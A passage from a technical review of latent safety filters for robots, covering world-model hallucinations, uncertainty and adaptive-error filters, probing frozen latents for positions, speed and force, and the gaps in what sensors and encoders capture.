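$$\max_t \lVert y_t(\pi_{\text{new}}) - y_t(\pi_{\text{old}}) \rVert \le \beta\, \lVert \pi_{\text{new}} - \pi_{\text{old}} \rVert$$

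Here $y_t$ is the pedestrian's state, including position, and $\beta$ limits how strongly that state responds to the car's controls. The guarantee holds only if $\beta$ is a correct limit, which is hard to know for real people. A person with a hand on the table might leave it there when the robot arm moves slowly but snatch it away, perhaps into the vase, when the robot arm speeds up.

### When the rollout is false

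Calibrating the classifier does not correct the latents it receives. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and a world model whose training data never included driving into a certain forbidden area. When the world model had to predict the result of driving there, the predicted car jumped to a safe place as soon as it left the situations covered by the training data. The classifier correctly classified the predicted car as safe, but the car itself would have been in the forbidden area. Researchers often call such false predictions hallucinations.

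The predicted latent can look perfectly ordinary, so checking whether it resembles the training data is not enough. What is unfamiliar is the combination of the current latent and the action. Like Wendl and colleagues, Seo and colleagues therefore measure disagreement between networks, in this case five to ten that each predict the next latent from that combination as a probability distribution $f_k$:

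$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict that the vase may wobble or settle, both terms are large and roughly cancel. If each network assigns high probability to a different outcome, only the first term is large. The difference therefore measures uncertainty due to gaps in what the networks have learned, and excludes randomness they have learned to predict.

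The filter treats high disagreement as another kind of failure by replacing the classifier's score with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive weight. This score then goes into the safety value equation, so the robot avoids unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. If even the safest action has too much disagreement, an extended version stops the robot and waits for help.

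Conformal calibration also sets $u_{\max}$, but it uses ordinary recordings because there are no labelled examples of hallucinations that have not happened yet. For the car, with a probability of at least 95%, at least 95% of the steps in a new recording should fall below the limit. This controls false alarms in familiar situations but does not limit how many hallucinations go undetected.

With few recordings near the edge of the danger zone, the ordinary filter classed 30% of unsafe car states as safe, and the new one 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions, the share of safe drives rose from 63% to 82%. In a simulated task where an arm pulled the middle block from a stack of three, the results over 1,000 starting positions were:

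| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With disagreement, noise not removed | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last row shows why Seo and colleagues subtract expected randomness. Without the subtraction, the arm failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of its tasks unfinished.

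The improvement was largest on a real robot arm playing Jenga. The researchers replayed 50 recorded movements that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the new one. But the blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement. The filter was unreliable on a very different tower, though it could detect that the tower was unfamiliar.

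### Learning from prediction errors

Several networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The images and actions still resembled the training data, so disagreement between the networks stayed below the alarm limit until the car crashed.

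Their filter uses evidence that arrives during the movement. Each new camera image shows how far the last prediction was from the latent that the encoder now computes:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$$

The filter draws a ball around the next predicted latent, with a radius $q$ based on recent errors, and searches it for the lowest safety value:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

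If predictions have been accurate, the ball is small and the result is close to the ordinary value. In the slippery area, the prediction errors grew, so the ball expanded and the filter intervened early enough for the robot to avoid the obstacle.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the permitted miss rate after each step. The experiments used a target miss rate of 20% and a step size of 0.05. If an error falls outside the ball, the rate changes from 0.20 to $0.20 + 0.05 \times (0.20 - 1) = 0.16$, so the next radius covers about 84% of past errors instead of 80%. An error inside the ball raises the rate to 0.21. Without a cap on the radius, this rule keeps the long-run share of misses near the target even if the data are not exchangeable. Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large ball would include latents that match no possible situation. Their guarantee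 for the capped version requires exchangeability, and recovery movements that are missing from the calibration recordings can violate that assumption.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, the disagreement filter had fewer failures than the adaptive filter, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Under those conditions, the arm completed the most tasks with the adaptive filter.

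They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying both failed and successful movements. When the movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, the adaptive and disagreement filters prevented many failures, while the ordinary filter prevented few. When images arrived ten frames late (about two thirds of a second), the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failed movements as the best competing filter.

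The adaptive method can respond only after an error has occurred. If the world model predicts everything correctly until the arm hits the hand, the first large error occurs at impact. The method also relies on the encoder's latest latent, so it can't correct for information the encoder never captured, such as the temperature of wax or the amount of rice in an opaque bottle in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

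### Changing the constraint at run time

All these filters learn one definition of failure in advance, and a new definition requires a new safety value. AnySafe, which Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, tested on a simulated car and a real sweeping arm, instead takes a picture of the unwanted outcome while the robot is in use. The encoder turns the picture into a latent $z_c$, and a small network $P$, called a projector, maps both latents into a space in which similar failures lie close together. The failure score is

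$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\operatorname{sim}\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big)$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The more the situation resembles the picture, the lower the score. During training, the system picks random images from its recordings as constraints, so that a single safety value $V(z; z_c)$ learns to handle many of them. Conformal calibration on pairs of matching images then decides how close a resemblance counts as failure. A lower permitted miss rate makes the robot keep a greater distance. The formal guarantee covers the similarity score, although the filter applies the threshold to the learned safety value, which has errors of its own.

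In simulation, AnySafe kept the car out of the chosen area from 92.4% of the safe starting positions, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed area. Without the projector, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states) fell from 94% to 76%. On a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, AnySafe detected a forbidden area that three fixed filters all missed, which lay between two of the areas they had been trained on.

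What a picture can forbid still depends on the labels used to train the projector. In both experiments those labels measured distance between positions, so a user could show where the sweets must not go but could not use a picture to forbid a different kind of harm. A picture of an injured hand would work only if the projector were trained on judgements about which situations are similarly harmful. The world model's training data would also have to include similar recordings, since Agrawal and colleagues assume that constraint images resemble that data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the picture with a written instruction, such as to avoid hitting certain objects, and aims for one filter that enforces only the constraints a person names.

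## Probing frozen latents for objects and physical quantities

A failure classifier can recognise a tipping vase only if its input latent encodes the vase's position and tilt in some form. Probing tests for such quantities one at a time. It usually starts with positions, angles and speeds, because a simulator logs them exactly and nobody has to label them by hand. Researchers call a quantity decodable if a probe can predict it from the latent on held-out data.

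### How a probing experiment works

In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) give the fullest account of the procedure. They trained world models on simulated laser scans instead of camera images. They then froze the encoder, ran it over every tenth frame of the recordings and paired each latent with the simulator's values for that frame. They used 72% of the recorded episodes to fit the probes, 8% to choose settings and 20% for testing. Splitting by episode matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If one frame went into training and the next into testing, a probe could score well just by memorising the training frames.

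They fitted two probes for each quantity. The linear probe is a weighted sum fitted with a penalty $\alpha$ on large weights:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \sum_i \lVert W z_i + b - y_i \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The nonlinear probe is a small network with two hidden layers of 512 units. For a latent of 192 numbers and a three-dimensional position, the linear probe has 579 parameters and the nonlinear probe has about 363,000. The nonlinear probe can find information that the linear one misses, but it can also learn more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the latent. Careful studies therefore add control tasks, which train the same probe on arbitrary labels.

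The angles 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers, so Oberweger and colleagues had the probe predict the unit vector $(\cos\gamma, \sin\gamma)$, which changes smoothly all the way round.

The test episodes were held out only from the probe's training. The world model's encoder had already trained on the same recordings, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the probe would work on a new table.

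The studies below report up to three measures. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between the probe's answer $\hat y_i$ and the true value $y_i$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2$$

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the answers follow a straight-line relationship with the true values, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relationship:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

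And $R^2$ compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

Correlation alone is a poor guide to whether a probe's reading can be used to trigger a stop. Suppose the gripper is 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm from the person's hand in four frames, and a probe predicts 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm. The correlation is 1, but the MSE is 4 and $R^2$ is 0.2. An alarm set to sound at 3 cm would stay silent with the gripper 2 cm from the hand, because the probe's prediction would be 4 cm.

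### Reading a pushed block

Push-T is a simple simulated task in which a dot (the agent) pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Maes and colleagues used it to compare LeWorldModel with two other joint-embedding models, PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM also learns its encoder from scratch, but with a seven-term loss. DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, pretrained on about 124 million images.

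| Quantity | Model | Linear probe: MSE / r | Nonlinear probe: MSE / r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | LeWorldModel | 0.052 / 0.974 | 0.004 / 0.998 |
| | PLDM | 0.090 / 0.955 | 0.014 / 0.993 |
| | DINO-WM | 1.888 / 0.977 | 0.003 / 0.999 |
| Block position | LeWorldModel | 0.029 / 0.986 | 0.001 / 0.999 |
| | PLDM | 0.122 / 0.938 | 0.011 / 0.994 |
| | DINO-WM | 0.006 / 0.997 | 0.002 / 0.999 |
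| Block angle | LeWorldModel | 0.187 / 0.902 | 0.021 / 0.990 |
| | PLDM | 0.446 / 0.745 | 0.056 / 0.972 |
| | DINO-WM | 0.050 / 0.979 | 0.009 / 0.995 |

Judging by the errors, Maes and colleagues seem to have scaled each quantity to a variance of 1. If so, always guessing the average would give an MSE of 1. LeWorldModel, trained without physical labels, beats PLDM throughout and comes close to DINO-WM.

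DINO-WM's linear probe for the agent's position has the highest correlation of the three models, but its MSE of 1.888 is apparently worse than guessing the average. The gripper and hand results have the same problem to a lesser degree. The nonlinear probe gets an error of 0.003 from the same latents, so they do encode the position, and the high error comes from the linear fit.

Results varied more on OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives the correlation for the linear probe, then for the nonlinear one.

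| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Gripper state | 0.938 / 0.976 | 0.876 / 0.967 | 0.943 / 0.982 |
| Joint velocity | 0.095 / 0.386 | 0.115 / 0.536 | 0.763 / 0.852 |
| Gripper rotation | 0.124 / 0.213 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.828 / 0.917 |
| Cube rotation | 0.062 / 0.164 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.176 / 0.304 |

A latent can encode a cube's position almost perfectly while containing almost no information about the gripper's orientation. The weak probe results for rotation are consistent with LeWorldModel's decoded rollouts, which also lose the gripper's angle.

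### When the two probes disagree

*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) repeats the Push-T probes on a variant of LeWorldModel that predicts the latent after a whole series of actions at once, instead of feeding each prediction into the next. The linear probe recovered the block's angle less accurately than in the original model, with an MSE of 0.314 against 0.187, but the nonlinear probe recovered it more accurately, with 0.009 against 0.021. The square root of the MSE gives the typical error, which rose from about 43% to 56% of the angle's normal spread for the linear probe and fell from about 14% to 9% for the nonlinear probe.

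A linear probe can find a quantity only if it varies along one straight direction in the latent space. Suppose two of the latent's numbers trace a circle as the block turns. Any weighted sum of them rises and falls during the turn, so it has the same value at two different angles. A small network can recover the angle from the two numbers. Fast LeWorldModel seems to encode the angle more precisely but in a more curved form. Gao and Xu attribute this to the training, because the latent has to preserve details that affect later contact in order to predict the result of a long series of pushes.

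The original model is therefore better for a reporter that applies a single weighted sum to each of thousands of futures, while the variant is better if the reporter can be a small network. A poor linear score is also weak evidence that a fact is missing from the latent.

The connection between linear readability and planning success looks weak at best, even though the planner compares latents by straight-line distance. Oberweger and colleagues found some support for it. In one of their point-cloud models, a linear probe predicted the block's angle with an $R^2$ of 0.89, and the planner solved 84% of Push-T tasks. In the other, the figures were 0.66 and 71%, although a nonlinear probe predicted the angle well from both models (0.99 and 0.96). But the two models in Gao and Xu's comparison both solved 96%, despite a sizeable gap in linear readability.

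### The same model, trained again

Probe scores also vary between training runs. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained LeWorldModel and PLDM for 50 passes through the data, where Maes and colleagues had used ten, and fitted the same two kinds of probe. On Push-T, the linear correlation for LeWorldModel's block angle was 0.998, compared with 0.902 in the earlier work. On the cube task, LeWorldModel's linear score for the cube's position fell from 0.997 to 0.765, while PLDM's score for the cube's rotation rose from 0.061 to 0.742. Longer training and differences in how each group sampled its data may each explain some of this. A score applies only to one set of trained weights, so anyone who retrains a world model has to probe it again.

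The retrained models also show that a probe can recover a quantity accurately from a model's latents without that quantity helping a planner much. Probes recovered the cube's rotation best from PLDM, but PLDM completed only 57% of the cube tasks. Zhang and colleagues' own model, Delta-JEPA, completed 79%, although probes recovered rotation poorly from it. The task requires only that the cube be in the right place, and a linear probe recovered position better from Delta-JEPA than from PLDM (0.983 against 0.860).

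### Speed from a still image

A probe for joint velocity can succeed for the wrong reason. Oberweger and colleagues computed each latent from a single scan, which shows no motion. Yet a nonlinear probe recovered the arm's joint velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.63 from their point-cloud version of Delta-JEPA, compared with 0.10 from their version of LeWorldModel.

Their explanation is that velocity correlates with the arm's configuration in the recordings. If the recorded arm usually slows down just before it grasps the cube, a probe can learn to output that usual low speed whenever the arm is in its pre-grasp pose. An arm that passes through the same pose at three times that speed produces the same scan, latent and reading. This is the case that matters for the person at the table, and held-out episodes from the same source would not expose the error because the arm behaves as usual in them too.

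The encoders in LeWorldModel and DINO-WM both take one image at a time, so DINO-WM's correlation of 0.852 for joint velocity can't come from motion in its encoder's input. It more likely reflects a finer record of the arm's pose.

Reading two latents avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to the difference between consecutive latents, $z_{t+1} - z_t$, to predict how far things had moved. In a task where a dot moves between two rooms, the linear correlation was 0.992 for Delta-JEPA and 0.765 for LeWorldModel. Delta-JEPA scored higher because its training requires a decoder to recover the robot's action from that same difference.

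A failed probe can also mislead. In the point-cloud study, the $R^2$ for the cube's rotation was about zero for both models. Oberweger and colleagues attribute this to the label rather than the latent, because a plain cube looks identical in 24 orientations and the one the simulator recorded cannot be determined from its shape. Camera images may contain additional clues, since a nonlinear probe for rotation reached 0.904 on the retrained PLDM.

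### From simulation to a real arm

Oberweger and colleagues also trained both models on 1,999 recordings of a real, remote-controlled robot arm. The scans in these recordings were noisy and incomplete, and the objects changed from one recording to the next. They tested the probes on 400 episodes.

| Nonlinear probe, average error | Point-cloud Delta-JEPA | Point-cloud LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
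| Gripper position | 2.1 cm | 5.5 cm |
| Gripper orientation | 7.9° | 19.0° |
| Gripper opening | 1.1 cm | 2.3 cm |

An error of 2.1 cm is small in a workspace about a metre across. A linear probe on Delta-JEPA's latents did nearly as well, with an error of 2.9 cm. In simulation, probes had located the gripper almost perfectly from both models' latents, so the simulated scores did not predict the gap between the models on real data.

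### Probing a predicted latent

Everything so far concerns latents that an encoder computed from real observations, but a planner uses predicted latents. Fitting a probe to observed latents, freezing it, and applying it to predicted ones tests whether it still works on them.

An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, did this for simulated robot arms. In the Square task, where an arm fits a square nut over a peg, the results were:

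| Quantity | Error on predicted latents | Error on observed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Object position | 21.9 mm | 25.3 mm |
| Gripper position | 25.8 mm | 29.6 mm |

It would be strange if the model represented the nut's position more accurately before the nut moved than after. The errors may be lower because predictions tend to average out visual detail, which would make a linear probe's estimates less noisy. An and colleagues conclude only that the two errors are comparable. The comparison is also coarse, since an independent prediction error of 10 mm would raise the probe's own 25.3 mm error to only about 27 mm.

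These predictions covered only one short series of actions from a real observation, so they don't show what a probe would output at the end of a long rollout. Gao and Xu measured how far predicted latents drift from the encoder's over 50 environment steps. The error grew with the horizon in both of their models, though more slowly in Fast LeWorldModel, but they did not convert it into millimetres.

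A second experiment by An and colleagues is closer to a safety check. They saved 200 situations, tried eight different actions from each, and used a frozen probe to read the predicted effect on the gripper. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.81 in the Square task and 0.84 in a two-arm task, so the readings changed with the action in roughly the right way. A planner needs this to tell a reach that clears the vase from one that doesn't. The experiment did not measure effects on the object.

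On observed latents, they also compared the latent trained for the task with features from a standard image classifier, which had never learned to predict a robot's actions. Both gave the nut's position with an error of 30 mm. Being able to read a position from a latent therefore doesn't show that the model encoded it as a result of learning to predict, since most good image encoders will contain it.

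### Video models

Models trained on large video collections cover far more than a simulated block. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained an attentive probe, a small network that learns which cells of the latent grid to weight most heavily. On Something-Something v2, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects, the probe chose the right description out of 174 for 77.3% of clips.

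They also used a probe to identify the next action in kitchen videos that stop one second before the action begins. The probe read both the encoder's latents and the model's predicted latents for the coming moment. Its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. Since the probe read both kinds of latent, this figure does not show how much the predictions contributed on their own.

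In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier V-JEPA without a probe. They measured its prediction error, which they call surprise, the same kind of signal that Cao and Bansal's filter uses. They showed the model pairs of videos, in which one video was possible and the other showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. On one standard test, surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. Models that predict pixels did little better than chance.

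Smaller models show a similar pattern. Surprise in LeWorldModel rose sharply when Maes and colleagues teleported an object, but not significantly when they changed its colour. In the models trained on real scans, surprise rose when Oberweger and colleagues moved or deleted an object and barely changed when they dropped half of all the points.

Surprise needs no labels, but it can't replace a measure of harm. A vase that falls off a table and breaks obeys the laws of physics, so a good world model will predict the fall and the surprise will be low.

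### From positions to damage

Positions help predict a collision because two of them give a distance. If a probe located the person's hand with the same 2.1 cm average error as the real gripper, and the two errors were independent, the error in their relative position would average about 3 cm. A reach that passes 2 cm from the hand would then be hard to distinguish from one that hits it, so an alarm would need a margin of several centimetres. The average may also understate the error at contact, because most frames show the gripper far from anything, whereas at contact it often hides the object it touches.

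How much harm a collision causes depends partly on the arm's speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the arm's kinetic energy, and speed is among the quantities these latents encode least reliably. Harm also depends on whether the vase is glass or plastic, and whether the arm brushes the hand or traps it against the table. None of the robot studies in this section probes for material, force, damage or injury. The failure classifiers for spills and toppled blocks come closer to detecting harm, but each was trained on examples of only one kind of accident.

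The video probes come closest to reading damage directly, because the 174 descriptions in Something-Something v2 include bending something until it breaks, tearing it in two and spilling it. But the 77.3% is an average over all the descriptions, so it does not show how well the probe recognises the ones that involve damage. The probe also classifies events in clips that the encoder has already encoded. To stop the arm in time, the probe would have to detect the break from a predicted latent, before the vase breaks.

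## Consequences the latent state does not contain

A reporter reads only the latent, so it gives the same output for any two situations with the same latent, whether the reporter is a single weighted sum or a large network. Suppose the vase hides the person's hand from the camera. The image is the same whether the hand is 2 cm or 10 cm from the arm's path, so no head, probe or failure classifier that reads this latent can distinguish a movement that will hit the hand from one that will miss it.

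Mootz and colleagues state this limit as a short proposition. Let $x$ be the physical situation and $g(x)$ the observation it produces, so that the latent is $E(g(x))$. For any reporter $r$,

$$E(g(x)) = E(g(x')) \;\Rightarrow\; r\big(E(g(x))\big) = r\big(E(g(x'))\big)$$

A filter must therefore make the same decision about the movement wherever the hidden hand is.

Two situations can share a latent because the sensors never recorded the difference, so that $g(x) = g(x')$, or because the encoder dropped a difference that the sensors did record. A second encoder that reads the same observations can recover only what the first one dropped. In a maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, for example, a second encoder recovered an obstacle that was visible in the camera image but missing from the planner's latent. Detecting the hand behind the vase would instead require another camera or a touch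 sensor.

### Why prediction errors may not give a warning

The filter by Cao and Bansal treats large prediction errors as a sign of danger. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the latent omits the danger without causing any such error. A simulated cart balances a pole and must stay on its track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it turns. In this frictionless system, the pole moves the same way wherever the cart is, so a model of the pole alone can predict its motion exactly.

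The researchers started two runs with identical poles but different cart positions and speeds. One cart left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the other left it at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latents and prediction errors were the same throughout, so a monitor that read only latents and actions could not have told the runs apart.

A missing quantity does not always rule out a safe filter. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of a situation, such as the distance to the hand, and let $x_z$ be a reference situation for the latent $z$. The fiber defect is the furthest that safety can fall below the reference among situations with that latent:

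$$D(z) = \sup_{x:\,E(g(x)) = z} \big(h(x_z) - h(x)\big)$$

If the reference distance is 10 cm and the hidden hand could be as close as 2 cm, the defect is 8 cm, so an extra margin of 8 cm covers it. In the cart example, the hidden distance can grow without limit, so no margin is large enough.

### What encoders drop

Joint-embedding training rewards latents that are predictable and spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can meet both criteria perfectly while discarding everything in the system that needs correcting. The proof concerns a system with a stable part, which settles by itself, and an unstable part, such as the tilt of a tipping vase, which grows unless something counteracts it. If the unstable part does not influence the stable one, the encoder can keep only the stable part,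 predict it without error and scale it to fit the required Gaussian distribution.

The proof shows only that this can happen. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) gives a reason training might cause it. In its analysis of linear models, the encoder shrinks quantities that are hard to predict, because they add to the prediction error, and may then drop them if the latent has too few dimensions. This applies when training also adjusts the encoding of the next image to reduce the prediction error, as it does in LeWorldModel. Accidents are often hard to predict, so information about them may be especially likely to be lost.

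Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, found a similar omission after training LeWorldModel on a scene with two plainly visible balls. A white ball bounced around by itself, and a red one moved only in response to the planner's actions. The distance between two latents had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the distance between the white ball's two positions, but about zero with the distance between the red ball's. The planner brought the red ball to its target in 1.1% of tests. When the researchers trained the model with an added head that had to predict features of both balls' positions, the red ball's correlation rose to 0.43 and the success rate to 92.4%. Distances between latents are an indirect test, though, and a probe might have found a faint trace of the red ball in the original model.

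### Speed and force

A single camera image, like a single laser scan, does not show speed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Frozen in a Frame*) tested the released LeWorldModel checkpoints for four tasks. They could read positions from single latents with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.98, but their linear probes for velocity did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

Probes that read three latents at once also failed. This is hard to reconcile with the Delta-JEPA study, in which a linear probe recovered movement from the difference between two LeWorldModel latents. The labels may explain the conflict, because one study used velocity and the other used how far things had moved between frames.

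Zhang and colleagues also started Push-T from pairs of states with the same positions and opposite velocities. The true paths were more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds, but the model's rollouts separated by less than 1% of that distance. The test was harsh because standard Push-T damps motion so heavily that the model had no examples of objects coasting. To address the problem, they added a second code to the latent, computed from the differences between successive frames. This reduced the final distance from the goal by 55% on a simulated pendulum that had to stop at a goal.

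Force is harder to read from the latent state. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) fitted linear probes to 13 frozen models, using videos with synchronised force measurements. For most of the models, the probes detected when contact occurred. But even the best probe explained at most 17% of the variation in contact force, and on the smaller of two datasets most probes were less accurate than always guessing the average. A reporter built this way might detect that the arm is touching the hand but not whether the arm is crushing it.

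Some of the missing force information must be visible, however. When Tristram and colleagues fine-tuned V-JEPA on force measurements from one dataset, it tracked force better on that dataset and on the other. Nobody has measured how much of the rest a better encoder could extract and how much needs a force sensor.

### The wax and the rice

Kim and colleagues tested how missing information affects the safety of a real robot arm. In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The researchers recorded 180 lifts with a colour camera and an infrared camera, and labelled overheating automatically from the brightness of the infrared image. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, and built a latent safety filter on each. By default, the arm left the pan where it was, so only the filter could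 prevent overheating.

In 20 trials per filter, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the camera-only filter lifted it in 15% of trials. Melting wax is visible, but it is an unreliable sign of temperature. Kim and colleagues call this an **estimation gap**, meaning that the observations don't determine whether the system is violating the constraint right now.

They also simulated a vehicle on a hot surface, where the camera image showed burn damage only after the vehicle had driven off. With infrared, the filter drove the vehicle away before it overheated. The camera-only filter had learned to avoid visible damage rather than overheating, so it kept the vehicle on the hot surface, where no damage ever became visible.

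In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. One world model used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. Both could recognise a spill once rice was on the plate. The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it. The camera-only model had predicted a failure probability below 0.2 for over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch had done so for only one sequence. The camera-only model has a **prediction gap**, meaning that it can recognise the failure when it happens but its earlier observations are not enough to foresee it.

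### Measuring the gaps

To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains given the observation. The ratio is 0 if the observation contains no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. The average cross-entropy loss of a linear probe on the encoder's output serves as an estimate of $H(Y \mid X)$. If 10% of frames show overheated wax, $H(Y)$ is 0.325, and a probe with a loss of 0.253 gives a ratio of $(0.325 - 0.253)/0.325 \approx 0.22$.

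| Input | Wax: ratio / accuracy | Rice: ratio / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.221 / 87.0% | 0.962 / 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 / 96.9% | 0.221 / 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 / 97.9% | 0.968 / 99.5% |

The camera's 87% accuracy on wax is inflated because most frames are safe. Its balanced accuracy was 62.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the ratio shows this weakness more clearly. The wax results come from only four recordings, the tenth of the 40 used for the final evaluation. The ratio is a lower bound, because a better probe might extract more information. Since the probe reads the encoder's output, we can't tell from a low ratio whether the sensor or the encoder is at fault.

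The camera's ratio for rice is nearly perfect, but the camera-only model failed to predict half of the spills. The ratio measures only information about the present, so detecting a gap in prediction requires a different test. Kim and colleagues ran both world models 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings and compared the predicted labels with what happened. Average accuracy again obscured the gap, at 98.2% for the camera-only model and 98.5% for the one with touch, presumably because most cases are easy. When the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

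### Training with a sensor that is later removed

Infrared cameras and touch sensors can be too costly or fragile for everyday use. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third world model that took only colour images as input but learned to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera.

The extra training did not add temperature information to the colour image, and the information ratio for this model's encoder was 0.15, no better than before. The training did improve predictions of what actions do. In one recorded lift, the original camera-only model had wrongly predicted that raising the pan would lead to overheating. The F1 score of the 16-step predictions, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.899 to 0.943. The model with infrared input scored 0.986.

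The new filter still timed its interventions poorly. Wax counted as overheated at an infrared brightness of 0.75. The filter with infrared input intervened at an average brightness of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07), while the new one intervened at 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21). Lifting a pan too early does little harm, but an arm that retreats from the person's hand at nearly random moments may never finish clearing the table.

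Reinforcement learning researchers had already trained world models with extra sensors, as in *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The results depend heavily on how the extra data are used in training. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, compared several methods on safe reinforcement learning tasks. Reconstructing the extra data from the agent's limited observations helped only marginally, and some methods did worse than SafeDreamer, which uses no extra data. PIGDreamer, which did best, trains a second world model on the simulator's full state, gives the cost head and critics access to it, and pulls the agent's own latent toward one that includes the extra information.

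Another approach is to predict the missing sensor's signal. Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining the Sense of Touch*, trained a model to predict touch readings from camera images and the robot's joint positions, then gave its predictions to the policy controlling the arm. On real tasks that depend on contact, predicted forces improved performance by 44.4% on average. They attribute the gain to weak visual cues becoming easier for the policy to use, not to information absent from the image. Under the shared-latent limit, the predictions cannot add information missing from both the images and the joint positions, because identical inputs must produce the same distribution of predicted touch. If a full and an empty bottle look alike and the joint positions are the same, the predicted touch cannot distinguish them.

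### Caution in place of information

Kim and colleagues made the filter more cautious without changing the rice model's latent state. They used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills, with a permitted miss rate of 12%, to set the alarm threshold. The threshold was a failure probability of 0.02 for the camera-only filter and 0.24 for the one with touch. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

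| Filter | Full bottle: rice spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters kept spills close to the target, but the camera-only filter did so by blocking most movements. It let the arm pour from full and empty bottles about equally often, as the limit predicts for a filter that can't distinguish them.

A robot can also act to get the missing information. The arm could weigh the bottle before tilting it, or move a camera until the hand behind the vase comes into view. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) argues for separating this information gathering from the safety check, so that a fast layer enforces safety while a slower one plans how to reduce the robot's uncertainty.

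## Measuring a probe for rare harm

Most movements of a working robot arm hurt nobody, so nearly every state that an injury probe reads is safe. Suppose the arm at the table passes through 100,000 states, 100 of them harmful, and the probe raises an alarm for 95% of the harmful states and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
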